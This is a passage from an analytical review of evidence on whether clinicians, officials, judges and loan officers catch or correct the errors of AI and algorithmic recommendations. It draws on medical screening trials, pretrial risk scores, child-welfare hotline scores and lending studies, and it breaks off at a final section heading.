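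Other trials test whether the model helps doctors on average. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, either with conventional resources alone or with GPT-4 as well. The median reasoning score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% interval −4 to 8 points). GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians did not use most of what the model could have contributed, which looks like underreliance. Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians had anchored on their first ideas, dismissed correct suggestions or written poor prompts, but they did not test these explanations.

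*From Tool to Teammate*, a later trial, gave 70 clinicians a custom GPT system that offered more help in comparing their reasoning with the AI's. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed and commented on each point. Average accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the clinician did, compared with 75% for clinicians with traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from either group that worked with it.

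The new workflow helped the doctors, but both groups scored slightly below the AI, so there is no sign that the doctors improved its results. The usual argument for keeping a doctor in charge needs evidence that doctors improve them. Epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis of a *JAMA* article, raises the possibility that physician supervision sometimes lowers accuracy.

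A 2025 study by Lam and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health* reported that physicians' input improved the diagnoses of generative AI models in complex cases. The trade publication HealthManagement covers the study in *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions*. The finding shows that physicians can know something useful that a model lacks. It is weaker evidence that they would notice a model's mistake during a busy clinic, because giving a model input differs from approving its output.

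Meta-analysis cannot yet show whether clinicians catch the errors of medical AI. For *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched four databases up to June 2025 and found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies. Only two of these contributed to the pooled result for diagnostic accuracy, a risk ratio of 1.59 in favour of clinicians with AI (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 32.74). The interval is so wide that correct diagnoses could be about twelve times rarer with AI or about thirty times more common.

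For combined scores of diagnosis and treatment, also from two studies, the gain was 4.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.7 to 9.1). Wang and colleagues' prediction interval, the range in which the result of a new study would probably fall, ran from −32 to +41 points, so the average is a poor guide to what any particular hospital should expect. AI improved the quality of documentation, but factual error rates of roughly 26% to 36% remained even with a clinician in the process.

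### What the screening trials show

The strongest evidence that AI helps in medicine comes from large trials in which clinicians used it on real patients. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women in the national breast-screening programme to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading. Sánchez reviews all three of its published analyses. In the full population of 105,934 women, the results were:

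| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% at the same time, so the AI in effect replaced most of the second readings. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly cleared, was the same in both groups. The programme therefore did not find the extra cancers simply by recalling more healthy women.

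The trial's most informative result about safety is the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that appear between screenings. If radiologists had become less careful with images the AI had cleared, and missed dangerous tumours as a result, this rate should have been higher with AI. It was slightly lower, and the trial showed statistically that it was not meaningfully worse. This is much better evidence than a reader study with planted errors, because it measures the consequences of missed cancers in ordinary screening.

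MASAI found that one way of combining radiologists and AI did at least as well as two radiologists. It had no AI-alone arm, so it does not show how the AI would have done by itself, and the radiologists may have corrected many of the AI's mistakes or almost none. About one cancer in five still got past both the radiologists and the AI and was found before the next screening.

The benefit to patients is also unclear. Per 100,000 women, AI support led to about 140 more cancers being found at screening but only about 21 fewer interval cancers, and the latter difference could be due to chance. Finding some of the additional cancers early may save lives, but others may have been growing too slowly ever to cause harm. MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, so its results cannot show how many were of each kind.

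Colonoscopy trials have produced similar gains. Repici and colleagues tested software that marks possible polyps during the examination in a trial of 685 patients. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. In another trial, with 1,058 patients, the share rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. Most of the extra adenomas in Repici's trial were small, and neither trial measured whether fewer people later got cancer.

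The endoscopist's contribution is easier to describe here, since she has to inspect whatever the software marks and decide what to do about it. The detection rate does not show how many growths the software missed, or how many of those she found herself. Sánchez suggests that AI works well in mammography and colonoscopy because it marks a specific place that a clinician can check with little effort. Checking a language model's diagnosis, by contrast, takes much the same reasoning as making one. His hypothesis fits both the research on verification effort and the poor results with GPT-4.

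### Alert fatigue

Clinicians can also err by ignoring correct advice. Hospitals know this mainly as alert fatigue, in which a system interrupts staff with unhelpful warnings so often that they stop paying attention to any of them. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) treats alert fatigue as the medical form of underreliance.

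Hundreds of US hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had independently evaluated it. The model was supposed to warn staff early of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. If investigating an alert takes five minutes, a nurse spends about 42 minutes on alerts for every real case she finds.

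Hospitals can easily count how often staff override alerts, but this count has the same weakness as an agreement rate. Suppose two doctors each receive 100 alerts, 12 of them real, and each overrides 90.

| | False alerts dismissed | Real alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor who examines each patient | 88 of 88 | 2 of 12 |
| A doctor who dismisses alerts at random | about 79 of 88 | about 11 of 12 |

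Two doctors can both override 90% of a system's alerts, yet one is an excellent check on the system because those alerts are wrong, while the other endangers patients by dismissing correct ones. Sánchez proposes that researchers evaluate disagreement and override rates as indicators of safety. These rates could be useful if hospitals also recorded which alerts had been right.

Even a careful doctor can catch the sepsis cases that produce no alert only if she keeps looking for sepsis in patients the system has not flagged. This model failed to flag most of the patients who had sepsis. No individual clinician could have recognised that pattern from her own cases. It took a follow-up of thousands of hospital stays to discover how badly the system was performing.

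AI does not reliably reduce the workload that makes people ignore alerts. In a 2026 meta-analysis, Gong and colleagues found that diagnostic imaging AI and decision support had mixed effects on clinicians' workload and sometimes increased it, although they rated this evidence as very low certainty. Clinicians may also have legal reasons to respond to alerts they consider useless. Sánchez notes that a doctor could be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one.

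### Detection after the AI is withdrawn

Clinicians can catch only the errors they can recognise by themselves, so it matters whether long use of AI weakens that ability. In *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Greengrass (2026) distinguishes three problems: deskilling, in which clinicians lose an ability they had; never-skilling, in which they never acquire it because the AI has always done that part of the work; and mis-skilling, in which they absorb the AI's errors into their own later reasoning.

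Direct evidence of deskilling is scarce. Sánchez found only one study that measured it, by Budzyń and colleagues in 2025, at four Polish centres that had introduced polyp-detection software. They compared colonoscopies performed without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, 1,443 in total, by 19 experienced endoscopists. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Exposure to AI was still associated with lower detection after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

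In 100 such examinations, that would mean finding adenomas in six fewer patients. The loss is smaller than the gains of roughly 9 and 14 percentage points in the two trials of colonoscopy with AI, so a clinic that always used the software might still find adenomas in more patients than it would without it. A clinic that used it only some of the time would have to weigh the gain in assisted examinations against the loss in the rest.

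However, the design leaves other explanations open. Endoscopists and patients were not randomly assigned, and the two periods fell at different times of year. The patients may also have differed. For example, once the software was available, doctors might have used it for the patients they thought most likely to have adenomas, which would have lowered the detection rate in the remaining examinations even if the doctors' skill had not changed. Three months is also too short to tell a temporary change of habit from a lasting loss of ability.

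Wang and Baiocchi would separate these explanations by comparing clinicians who have used an AI and then lose access to it with similar clinicians who never had it, over the same period. The Polish study had no group that never had the AI. Its endoscopists were also experienced, so it does not show what happens to trainees who learn with the software from the start.

Budzyń and colleagues also did not test whether the endoscopists missed more of the polyps that the software failed to mark. If the endoscopists' own detection had declined, they probably missed more of these polyps, and their check on the AI would weaken the longer a hospital used it. A hospital could test for this by having endoscopists do a random sample of examinations without the software every few months. These examinations would reveal a fall in their detection rate long before the number of patients with cancer rose.

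## Do officials and judges correct the algorithms that advise them?

Public agencies can seldom check whether their decisions were right, as a hospital can by following its patients to learn which scans an AI misread. Researchers therefore often count how many times officials overrule an algorithm, which is easier than finding out whether the officials were right to overrule it.

*Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion* (Putri and Syahrina, 2026) reviewed 21 case studies from 2020 to 2025 of how automated systems changed officials' freedom to judge cases for themselves. Officials lost the most freedom in employment services and the least in policing, though only one study was about police and only one about courts. In Poland, employment advisers overrode their algorithm in fewer than 4% of cases. If the algorithm put one job seeker in five in the wrong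 category, the advisers corrected at most a fifth of its mistakes.

Officials can also change a result without overriding it. In an American child-welfare agency, some caseworkers altered the scores they entered into an algorithm so that foster families would receive higher payments. In Portugal's employment service, some workers accepted the system's results only to justify a decision or satisfy a requirement. A log of overrides would not show the caseworkers' changes, and it would make the Portuguese workers appear to rely on the system.

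In the only court study in the review, Dutch paralegals correctly predicted the judge's decision 67% of the time without a decision support system and 48% of the time with one. The study used the judge's decision as the right answer, whether or not the judge was right.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites figures showing that officials in Catalonia, Spain, disagree only 3.2% of the time with RisCanvi, a system that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending. Only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. Together, these figures are weak evidence that officials defer too much, because the first covers all ratings and the second only the high ones. A group in which 18% reoffend may still be much riskier than the rest, and closer supervision by the prison service may have kept some of its members from reoffending.

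### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be able to override the algorithm, and others require that officials' involvement be meaningful. All rest on the assumption that people can oversee an algorithm effectively. Green argues from the research that people mostly cannot, because they are bad at judging the quality of an algorithm's predictions and at deciding when to depart from them. One of his points, as Agudo and colleagues summarise it, is that judging whether a prediction is accurate is harder than making one's own.

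His second criticism is that these policies do harm. An agency can justify adopting a faulty or controversial algorithm by pointing to the official who checks it. This gives the public a false sense of security and lets the agency and vendor shift responsibility to that official when something goes wrong.

Green proposes that institutional oversight replace human oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show evidence that any planned human oversight will work. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the public approved.

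Laux (2023) accepts that human overseers are unreliable but draws a milder conclusion than Green. He proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives, and he distinguishes officials who help make a decision from those who correct it afterwards. This is compatible with much of Green's proposal, since Laux and Green both want institutions to stop assuming that reviewers are competent.

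*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) challenges Green more directly. It found that child-welfare workers often departed from risk scores that a technical fault had made wrong. One case doesn't refute Green, whose claim is about what agencies can count on, but it does count against reading him as saying that people are incapable of oversight. Under his proposal, an agency with evidence like this would have a good argument for keeping its reviewers.

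### Advice that fits a stereotype

Officials may also correct an algorithm more readily for some people than for others. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested for this selective adherence in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made decisions about teachers' employment using a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that contradicted the prediction.

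| Experiment | Participants | Automation bias | Selective adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 citizens | Not found | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 citizens | Not found | Found |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | Not found | Not found |

"No automation bias" here means that people followed the algorithm no more than they followed the human expert. They could still have followed both too much, so the result does not show that they caught the algorithm's errors. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. They did the same with the human expert's advice, which suggests that the problem lies in how people treat advice generally.

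The civil servants in the third experiment, who were the most relevant sample, did not show the pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran the experiment shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm had contributed to false accusations of fraud. They suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, which is plausible but is an explanation after the fact. The result does not show how civil servants behave in a country without a recent scandal.

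An American experiment by Green and Chen (2019) had a similar result to the second Dutch experiment. Participants agreed more with a risk assessment when it rated a black defendant as high-risk or a white defendant as low-risk.

In *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), 260 German-speaking participants, most with no recruitment experience, reviewed an algorithm's scores for job applicants. In each of two rounds, they saw eight applicants and could change any score. For half of the participants, the algorithm scored applicants with Turkish names about 10% lower than equally qualified Germans and never put them in the final selection.

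When asked directly, 54 of the 130 people with the biased algorithm (about 41%) said that it favoured Germans. Of the 130 people with the unbiased algorithm, 15 said the same. If a similar share of the first group would have said so even without any bias, only about a third noticed the bias.

Participants made more changes to the biased scores than to the unbiased ones, mostly in the right direction. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that they narrowed the gap between Turkish applicants and their German counterparts by about 4 points more with the biased algorithm than with the unbiased one. The biased algorithm had created a gap of roughly 10 points, so more than half of the discrimination remained after their review. Participants who made more changes were no more likely to say they had noticed the bias, perhaps because they fixed individual scores that looked wrong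 without seeing a pattern.

The study's evidence for selective adherence is weak. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach compared three measures of attitudes toward Turkish people with how much participants changed the scores in each round. One of the six correlations was significant (r = −0.156, p = 0.012), but six independent tests would produce at least one significant result by luck about 26% of the time. Judging by the p-value, the test also included all 260 participants, half of whom had no biased advice to follow. Participants with more negative feelings toward Turkish people reported the bias less often, but those feelings explained only about 5% of the variation in reporting.

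### Judging a defendant before or after seeing the AI's advice

In the Dutch and German experiments, people saw the advice from the start, as they do in most public agencies. Agudo and colleagues tested whether it helps to have people judge the case before seeing the advice. They modelled the task on RisCanvi's interface, where an official sees the system's rating and then confirms or changes it. They asked about guilt instead of reoffending so that each case would have a right answer.

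In the first experiment, 150 members of the Spanish public read witness statements about three defendants. The statements about each defendant pointed clearly or fairly clearly to guilt or to innocence. Participants judged the probability of guilt as high, medium or low, one group after seeing a supposed AI's rating and the other before seeing it. The AI rated the probability only as high or low, and it was right about the first two defendants and wrong about the third.

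| The case in which the AI was wrong | Saw the AI first (76 people) | Judged first (74 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement correct | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Correct when confirming or modifying the AI's rating | 34.2% | 43.2% |
| Accepted the AI's rating | 19.7% | 13.5% |
| Changed it to "medium" | 46.1% | 43.2% |

People who judged before seeing the wrong rating were correct 66.2% of the time, far more often than the group that had already seen it. Once they saw the rating, their accuracy fell to 43.2%, which was no longer significantly better than the other group's.

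Few people in either group accepted the wrong rating, and the difference between the groups was small. The most common response was to compromise on "medium". A study that counted only acceptances as errors would have reported an error rate under 20%, although most participants ended up with a wrong answer. In a real prison service, the records would show that an official who changed "high risk" to "medium" had overruled the algorithm, even if the correct rating was "low".

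The second experiment had 260 Spanish speakers from several countries, nine cases and even clearer testimony. In the cases where the AI was wrong, people who judged before seeing its rating gave innocent defendants an average of 18 on a guilt scale from 0 to 100, while those who saw the rating first gave them 28. For guilty defendants, the averages were 80 and 71. After everyone had seen the wrong ratings, the two groups again performed alike, and only about 30% of each group got all three of these cases right.

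In the first experiment, seeing the AI's output first did help with the two cases the AI got right. Among people who saw it first, 63.2% judged both correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who made their own judgment first. The larger experiment found no significant benefit, perhaps because the cases were so obvious that people needed little help.

Agudo and colleagues propose that a third person or a committee settle disagreements between the official and the AI. Their results support keeping a record of the official's first judgement, since the final one loses much of its value. They did not test the third person, who would also see the AI's answer and might be drawn toward it in the same way. The participants were all laypeople, so a judge with years of experience of unreliable testimony could respond differently.

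### Outcomes that courts never see

Evidence from real courts is more realistic, but it lacks some outcomes, a gap that these experiments avoid. When a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, a risk score may estimate how likely the defendant is to miss a hearing or commit a crime. Researchers can later see what a released defendant did, but they can't learn what a detained defendant would have done if released.

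| | Judge releases | Judge detains |
|---|---|---|
| Score favours release | Outcome known | Outcome unknown |
| Score favours detention | Outcome known | Outcome unknown |

A researcher can therefore check whether a judge was right to release a defendant against the score's advice, but not whether she was right to detain one. If she detains many harmless people whom the score favored releasing, those errors will not be visible. Researchers also cannot calculate her catch rate, the share of the score's errors that she corrects, because they would need to know every case in which the score was wrong.

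Comparing a score's predictions with how often released defendants reoffend cannot show whether the score was wrong or the judge chose well. Suppose a score predicts that 30% of high-risk defendants will reoffend, but only 15% of those the judge releases do. The score may be too pessimistic, or the judge may have released the defendants who had jobs and whose families came to court, and kept the dangerous ones in jail.

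A randomized trial can recover part of the missing information. Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases without a score and 1,000 similar cases with one, assigned at random, and releases 700 defendants in each group. Of those released, 140 reoffend in the group without scores and 120 in the group with them. Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would reoffend if released, B. The judge detained B − 140 of them without the score and B − 120 with it. With the score, she therefore detained 20 more people who would have reoffended and released 20 more who did not reoffend, whatever the value of B.

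But researchers cannot learn B itself from such a trial, so they cannot tell how many mistakes the judge makes in total. The trial also provides less information about how accurate the score would be by itself, because when the score favours release and the judge detains the defendant, the outcome is unknown in both groups. Researchers can therefore only calculate a range for the score's accuracy.

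### How judges use risk scores

In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial risk score, in a randomly chosen half of cases. Imai and colleagues (2023) found that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. They also found signs that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men rated as risky.

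Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) analyzed the same trial using reasoning like that in the example above. They found that the score did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions about whether to require cash bail. They also estimated that replacing the judge with the score alone would have made decisions worse. On this evidence, the judge was a useful check on the score.

By contrast, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the judges they studied elsewhere did worse than the algorithm would have when they overrode its recommendation, and that most of these overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. To estimate what detained defendants would have done if released, the study used the fact that courts assign similar defendants to judges more or less at random, and that some judges release many more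 of them than others. Defendants whom only lenient judges release indicate how those detained by strict judges would have behaved.

The two results need not conflict, because the courts and algorithms were different and the Wisconsin trial had too few judges to represent the profession. Angelova and colleagues found that the better judges made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and reacted less to dramatic but uninformative events. A court that wanted its judges to correct a risk score could therefore check whose overrides turn out well before encouraging all its judges to override more.

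Judges override some risk scores for reasons other than accuracy. In Virginia, where judges received risk scores when sentencing people for serious crimes, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores, but found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending. The judges were systematically lenient with young defendants, although youth is one of the strongest predictors of further crime. They may well have known this and thought that a 19-year-old deserves less blame. A study that assessed only how well the judges predicted crime would count this leniency as underreliance on the scores.

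Discretion can also work against particular groups. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, Albright (2019) found that Kentucky judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more often. Both patterns widened the racial gap after Kentucky adopted the score. These overrides mostly made decisions harsher, so the outcomes of released defendants cannot be used to tell whether the judges had good reasons for them.

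De-Arteaga and colleagues also describe a Maryland study in which some recommended sentences were known to be wrong, because people had miscalculated them under the state's guidelines. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but for violent offences they were more likely to go along with those that were too low.

### The call screeners who departed from wrong scores

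People made the errors in Maryland, but in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a computer fault created a similar test of an algorithm. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, they saw a score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records, that estimated the risk to the children. If the score for the risk that a child would have to leave home reached 18, the system marked the investigation "mandatory", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case.

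The county later discovered that the system had been miscalculating some of the inputs, for example by counting zero past events when the records listed some. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores the workers should have seen and compared them with what the workers did, using 11,802 reports from before and after the county introduced the system.

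The workers clearly paid attention to the score. The share of reports they investigated stayed at about 45%, but for cases that deserved the mandatory label it rose from 58% to 71%. At the same time, they departed from the score more often when it was wrong:

- When the displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, they investigated almost 60% of cases. For other cases with the same displayed scores, they investigated about 30%.
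- When the system wrongly marked a case as mandatory, they closed it without an investigation 43% of the time. For all cases marked as mandatory, right or wrong, the figure was 34%.

Workers found many of the children whose risk the system had understated, and so avoided errors of omission. Even when a case should have been marked as mandatory but its score was more than 12 points too low, they investigated about as often as when the label appeared. They were much worse at recognising false alarms, and investigated 57% of the cases wrongly marked as mandatory.

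A "wrong" score here is one that differs from the recalculated score, which could also be wrong about the child. De-Arteaga and colleagues partly address this problem by looking at what investigators found. In the same 11-to-15 range, the agency offered services after more than half of the investigations where the score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. So the workers had picked out families who investigators thought needed help. As with detained defendants, nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the cases the workers closed.

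De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the workers succeeded, though they could only discuss these with county staff, not test them. The workers heard the call, and they could still open the administrative records, where the family's history was correct even if it had been set to zero when the score was calculated. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score was introduced. People hired later might not have acquired the same skill, a version of the never-skilling problem in medicine.

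The fault was also unusually easy to compensate for, because the right information was in another window. If a model had learned a misleading pattern from past cases, the records would not show the error in this way. Workers made up for many of the wrong scores but apparently did not identify the fault behind them. They could have made all of these good decisions by reading the files carefully, without suspecting that the scores were wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have identified the fault if the system had displayed the inputs it used, but add that they might then have trusted the display and stopped opening the records.

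The study is the best field evidence that officials can be an effective check on an algorithm. It supports giving officials the authority to disagree, independent access to the facts, and time to review them, although many agencies buy decision support to save that time.

### Which cases reach the reviewer

In Allegheny County, a worker handled every call. An agency that processes thousands of documents may send only some of the AI's outputs to a person, for instance those on which the AI seems uncertain. The share of all errors that the agency corrects is then

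$$\text{share of errors sent to the reviewer} \times \text{her catch rate on them}$$

In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) shows how much the first factor can vary. She had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics and compared its answers with those of human coders. She set up the task in eight reasonable ways, for example with or without sample answers, and accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%. She then applied the same rule to all eight versions, under which an output goes to a human reviewer if the model's confidence score is below 0.99.

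| | Standard version | Version that reasons step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of all outputs | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| Outputs sent for review | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy of outputs not sent | 83.6% | 68.7% |
| Share of all errors sent for review (calculated) | about 65% | under 2% |

Across the eight versions, the rule sent between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs for review. With the standard version, a reviewer who caught 40% of the errors she saw would correct about 26% of all errors. With the step-by-step version, the same reviewer would correct less than 1%, and even a reviewer who caught every error she saw would correct less than 2%. An agency would miss this difference if it tested only the model's accuracy and the reviewer's skill.

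This may happen because, when the model reasons before it answers, Yorke's procedure reads its confidence at a point before the final answer. The score may then not describe the answer at all, so the result does not show that reasoning makes models overconfident. The result still shows that an agency could accidentally lose nearly all of its human review by changing a prompt and keeping the same review rule.

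An agency could instead send a reviewer the cases on which several versions disagree. In Yorke's data, that would have missed more than half of the standard version's errors, because all eight versions gave the same answer on 191 questions where the human coders had chosen a different one. The coders may have been wrong about some of these. When an MP asked about a women's refuge in financial crisis, the coders filed the question under law and crime, while three versions of the model chose social welfare, and either choice seems defensible.

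No reviewers took part in Yorke's experiment, so it sets only an upper limit on what they could have corrected. Agencies that use AI to choose whom to investigate face the same limit. Putri and Syahrina describe the Dutch system SyRI, which used risk profiles to select people for fraud investigations. Investigators could clear people the system had wrongly selected, but they never saw the files of those it had wrongly passed over. Adding a random sample of unselected cases to their queue would be a simple remedy, and it would also let the agency estimate how many errors it was missing.

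## Do lenders, advisers and auditors improve on AI recommendations?

Systematic reviews contain little evidence about finance professionals. Three of the 35 studies in Romeo and Conti's review of automation bias are about finance, and the review describes a lending experiment by Dikmen and Burns in which the participants were students. Most of the experts in Buschmeyer and colleagues' review were physicians. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveys more than 100 papers, but it focuses on how researchers designed the studies. The more useful evidence on finance comes from individual studies, several of them conducted inside banks and lending companies.

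### Why rejecting good advice may cost more in finance

Much of the concern in medicine is that clinicians accept wrong advice, but in finance there are reasons to expect more damage from rejecting right advice. One is that the AI is often the better forecaster. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of small-business loans by Liu and one of car loans by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams. In both, a machine alone outperformed human lenders. The lenders in the car-loan study underpriced some loans to win business, and they were worse at using hard data in complex cases. A loan officer who overrides a better forecaster will usually be wrong unless she has information that it lacks.

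A bank can also cover a default with the interest from other loans, so it cares about the average result. Medical gains and losses mostly can't offset each other in this way, since avoided biopsies don't make up for a missed tumour. Suppose a loan of 10,000 euros earns 1,200 euros if the borrower repays and loses 6,000 if he defaults. An officer who approves loans that the AI would refuse then needs five out of six borrowers to repay to break even. She may find many good borrowers whom the AI misjudged and still lose money on her overrides.

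### A banker who reviews the AI, and a customer who takes the advice

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) followed AI advice from the banker to the customer at a large German savings bank. The bank was considering letting customers invest in other people's personal loans. The AI was a neural network trained on about a million past loans to predict which borrowers would default. It was right 73% of the time on loans outside its training data.

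In the first stage, 27 bankers each assessed ten loans, once unaided and once after seeing the AI's risk rating. Their final recommendations on whether to invest matched the AI's in 70% of cases and were right 3 percentage points less often than the AI's, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.23). Based on a rough calculation from the p-value, the true difference could be anywhere from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 2, so the bankers may have made the advice less accurate. Yang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that giving bankers the final say did not compromise the advice.

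The bankers disagreed with the AI in 30 cases out of 100 and were 3 percentage points less accurate than it was. Because each decision was yes or no, every disagreement either corrected an error or created one, so for every 100 cases they must have corrected 13 or 14 recommendations and spoiled 16 or 17. If the AI was right on about 70% of these loans, as it was on the ten that customers later saw, disagreeing at random would have corrected 9 and spoiled 21. The bankers had some ability to recognise the AI's errors, but apparently not enough to improve on its recommendations.

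Yang and colleagues randomly assigned only the customers to different conditions. The 130 customers they analysed decided whether to invest 100 euros in each of ten loans, both before and after receiving advice. One group learned that the advice came from an AI, and another that it came from a banker working with an AI. Customers in a third group got the same advice as the second but were told only about the banker.

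Customers' final decisions matched the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when it came from a banker and an AI than when it came from an AI alone (95% interval about 6.5 to 24.5). The advice from the banker and AI was no more accurate. The AI and the bankers were each right on seven of the ten loans and disagreed on two, where the bankers corrected one error and introduced another. Whether customers knew that the banker had used an AI made no significant difference. The effect was strongest for risky loans. A later online experiment linked it to emotional trust in the adviser and found no sign that people followed the banker because they expected her to be more accurate.

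Customers in the banker-and-AI group also had higher payoffs, by 45% on the published estimate. That probably overstates the gain in money, because the analysis uses the logarithm of payoffs, which gives very heavy weight to total losses. Keeping a customer's 100 euros out of a loan that returned nothing in 8 more decisions out of 100 would be enough to produce the 45%, but would save an average of only 8 euros per decision. Most of the payoffs were also hypothetical, because only 20 participants, chosen by lottery, were paid the result of one of their decisions.

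These customers lost money by distrusting a reasonably good AI, and involving a banker reduced their distrust. But a banker who makes advice more persuasive without making it more accurate would also make customers more likely to follow bad advice. Yang and colleagues warn that customers could be worse off if the AI were unreliable.

### When private information makes an override useful

The German bankers saw the same seven facts about each loan as the AI, so they had little to add. Suppliers who deal with the same customers every month may know more. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) studied 428 firms that sell goods on credit and use a scoring company's AI to help decide how much each customer may owe. In December 2018, a random half of the firms got a slider to adjust the recommended credit line. They used it to move credit between customers and did not lend more overall.

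Over the next two months, late payments fell by 13% more in the slider group than in the control group. The benefit came mainly from private firms with no social media accounts, about which the AI had the least public information. The extra discretion made no measurable difference for listed companies or for private firms that used social media.

Where several suppliers competed for a customer, extra discretion made payment worse. The suppliers may have knowingly accepted this risk to win business, since total orders grew much more in the slider group. But the order data did not identify individual customers, so they cannot show whether the riskier credit brought in the extra sales.

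Firms without the slider could also depart from the AI's advice, and often did, so the experiment compares more discretion with less. It does not show how the AI would have performed with no human involved. Two months is also a short time to judge credit decisions. Costello and colleagues had not registered their subgroups in advance, and Costello sat on the scoring company's advisory board.

Chen and colleagues examined about 18,500 loans that officers at a Chinese online lender approved in 2024. The company had let its AI make every decision from 2021 until mid-2023. Then a cap on interest rates left the AI less able to charge risky borrowers more, and it refused so many applicants that it held back the company's growth. The company hired loan officers to make the final decisions, mainly to approve more loans and secondarily to catch bad ones. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the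 loans the officers approved.

The officers' decisions earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, about 1.7% less than the 13,377 yuan that Chen and colleagues estimated for the AI's terms. The officers did better than the AI on 52% of loans, but their worst decisions lost much more than their best ones gained. The table shows when their involvement helped, with the published effects converted into percentage points of the loan amount.

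| Circumstances of the decision | Change in the officer's contribution |
|---|---|
| She used information the AI lacked, such as a family's willingness to help repay | +0.2 to +0.9 |
| She had a personal connection to the case or was under pressure to meet targets | −0.6 to −1.1 |
| The case was complex, for example in an industry she did not know | −0.7 to −1.4 |
| She was probably tired, as in the half hour before dinner | −0.2 to −0.4 |

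In July 2024, the company began to judge officers explicitly by how many of their loans defaulted. After that, private information improved the officers' decisions more, and personal connections harmed those decisions less. But complexity and fatigue did more harm than before, perhaps because the new policy demanded more careful thought. A lender that wants better overrides may therefore need to change both how it rewards officers and how many cases it gives them.

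The estimate of the AI's profit is less certain than these comparisons. It assumes that borrowers would have accepted and repaid loans at the AI's average rate of 18.2% as reliably as they did at the officers' 14.5%. It also includes loans that the AI wanted to refuse, using the terms the AI proposed in case they were approved, so the 1.7% does not show what the company would have earned by following the AI. The data contain no refused applications, so nobody can tell whether an officer was right to refuse a borrower whom the AI had recommended.

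ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes another field experiment, in which Tian Lu of Arizona State University found that loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. If the officers' main problem had been relying too little on AI, this encouragement should have made their decisions worse.

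### Reviewers and a discriminatory AI

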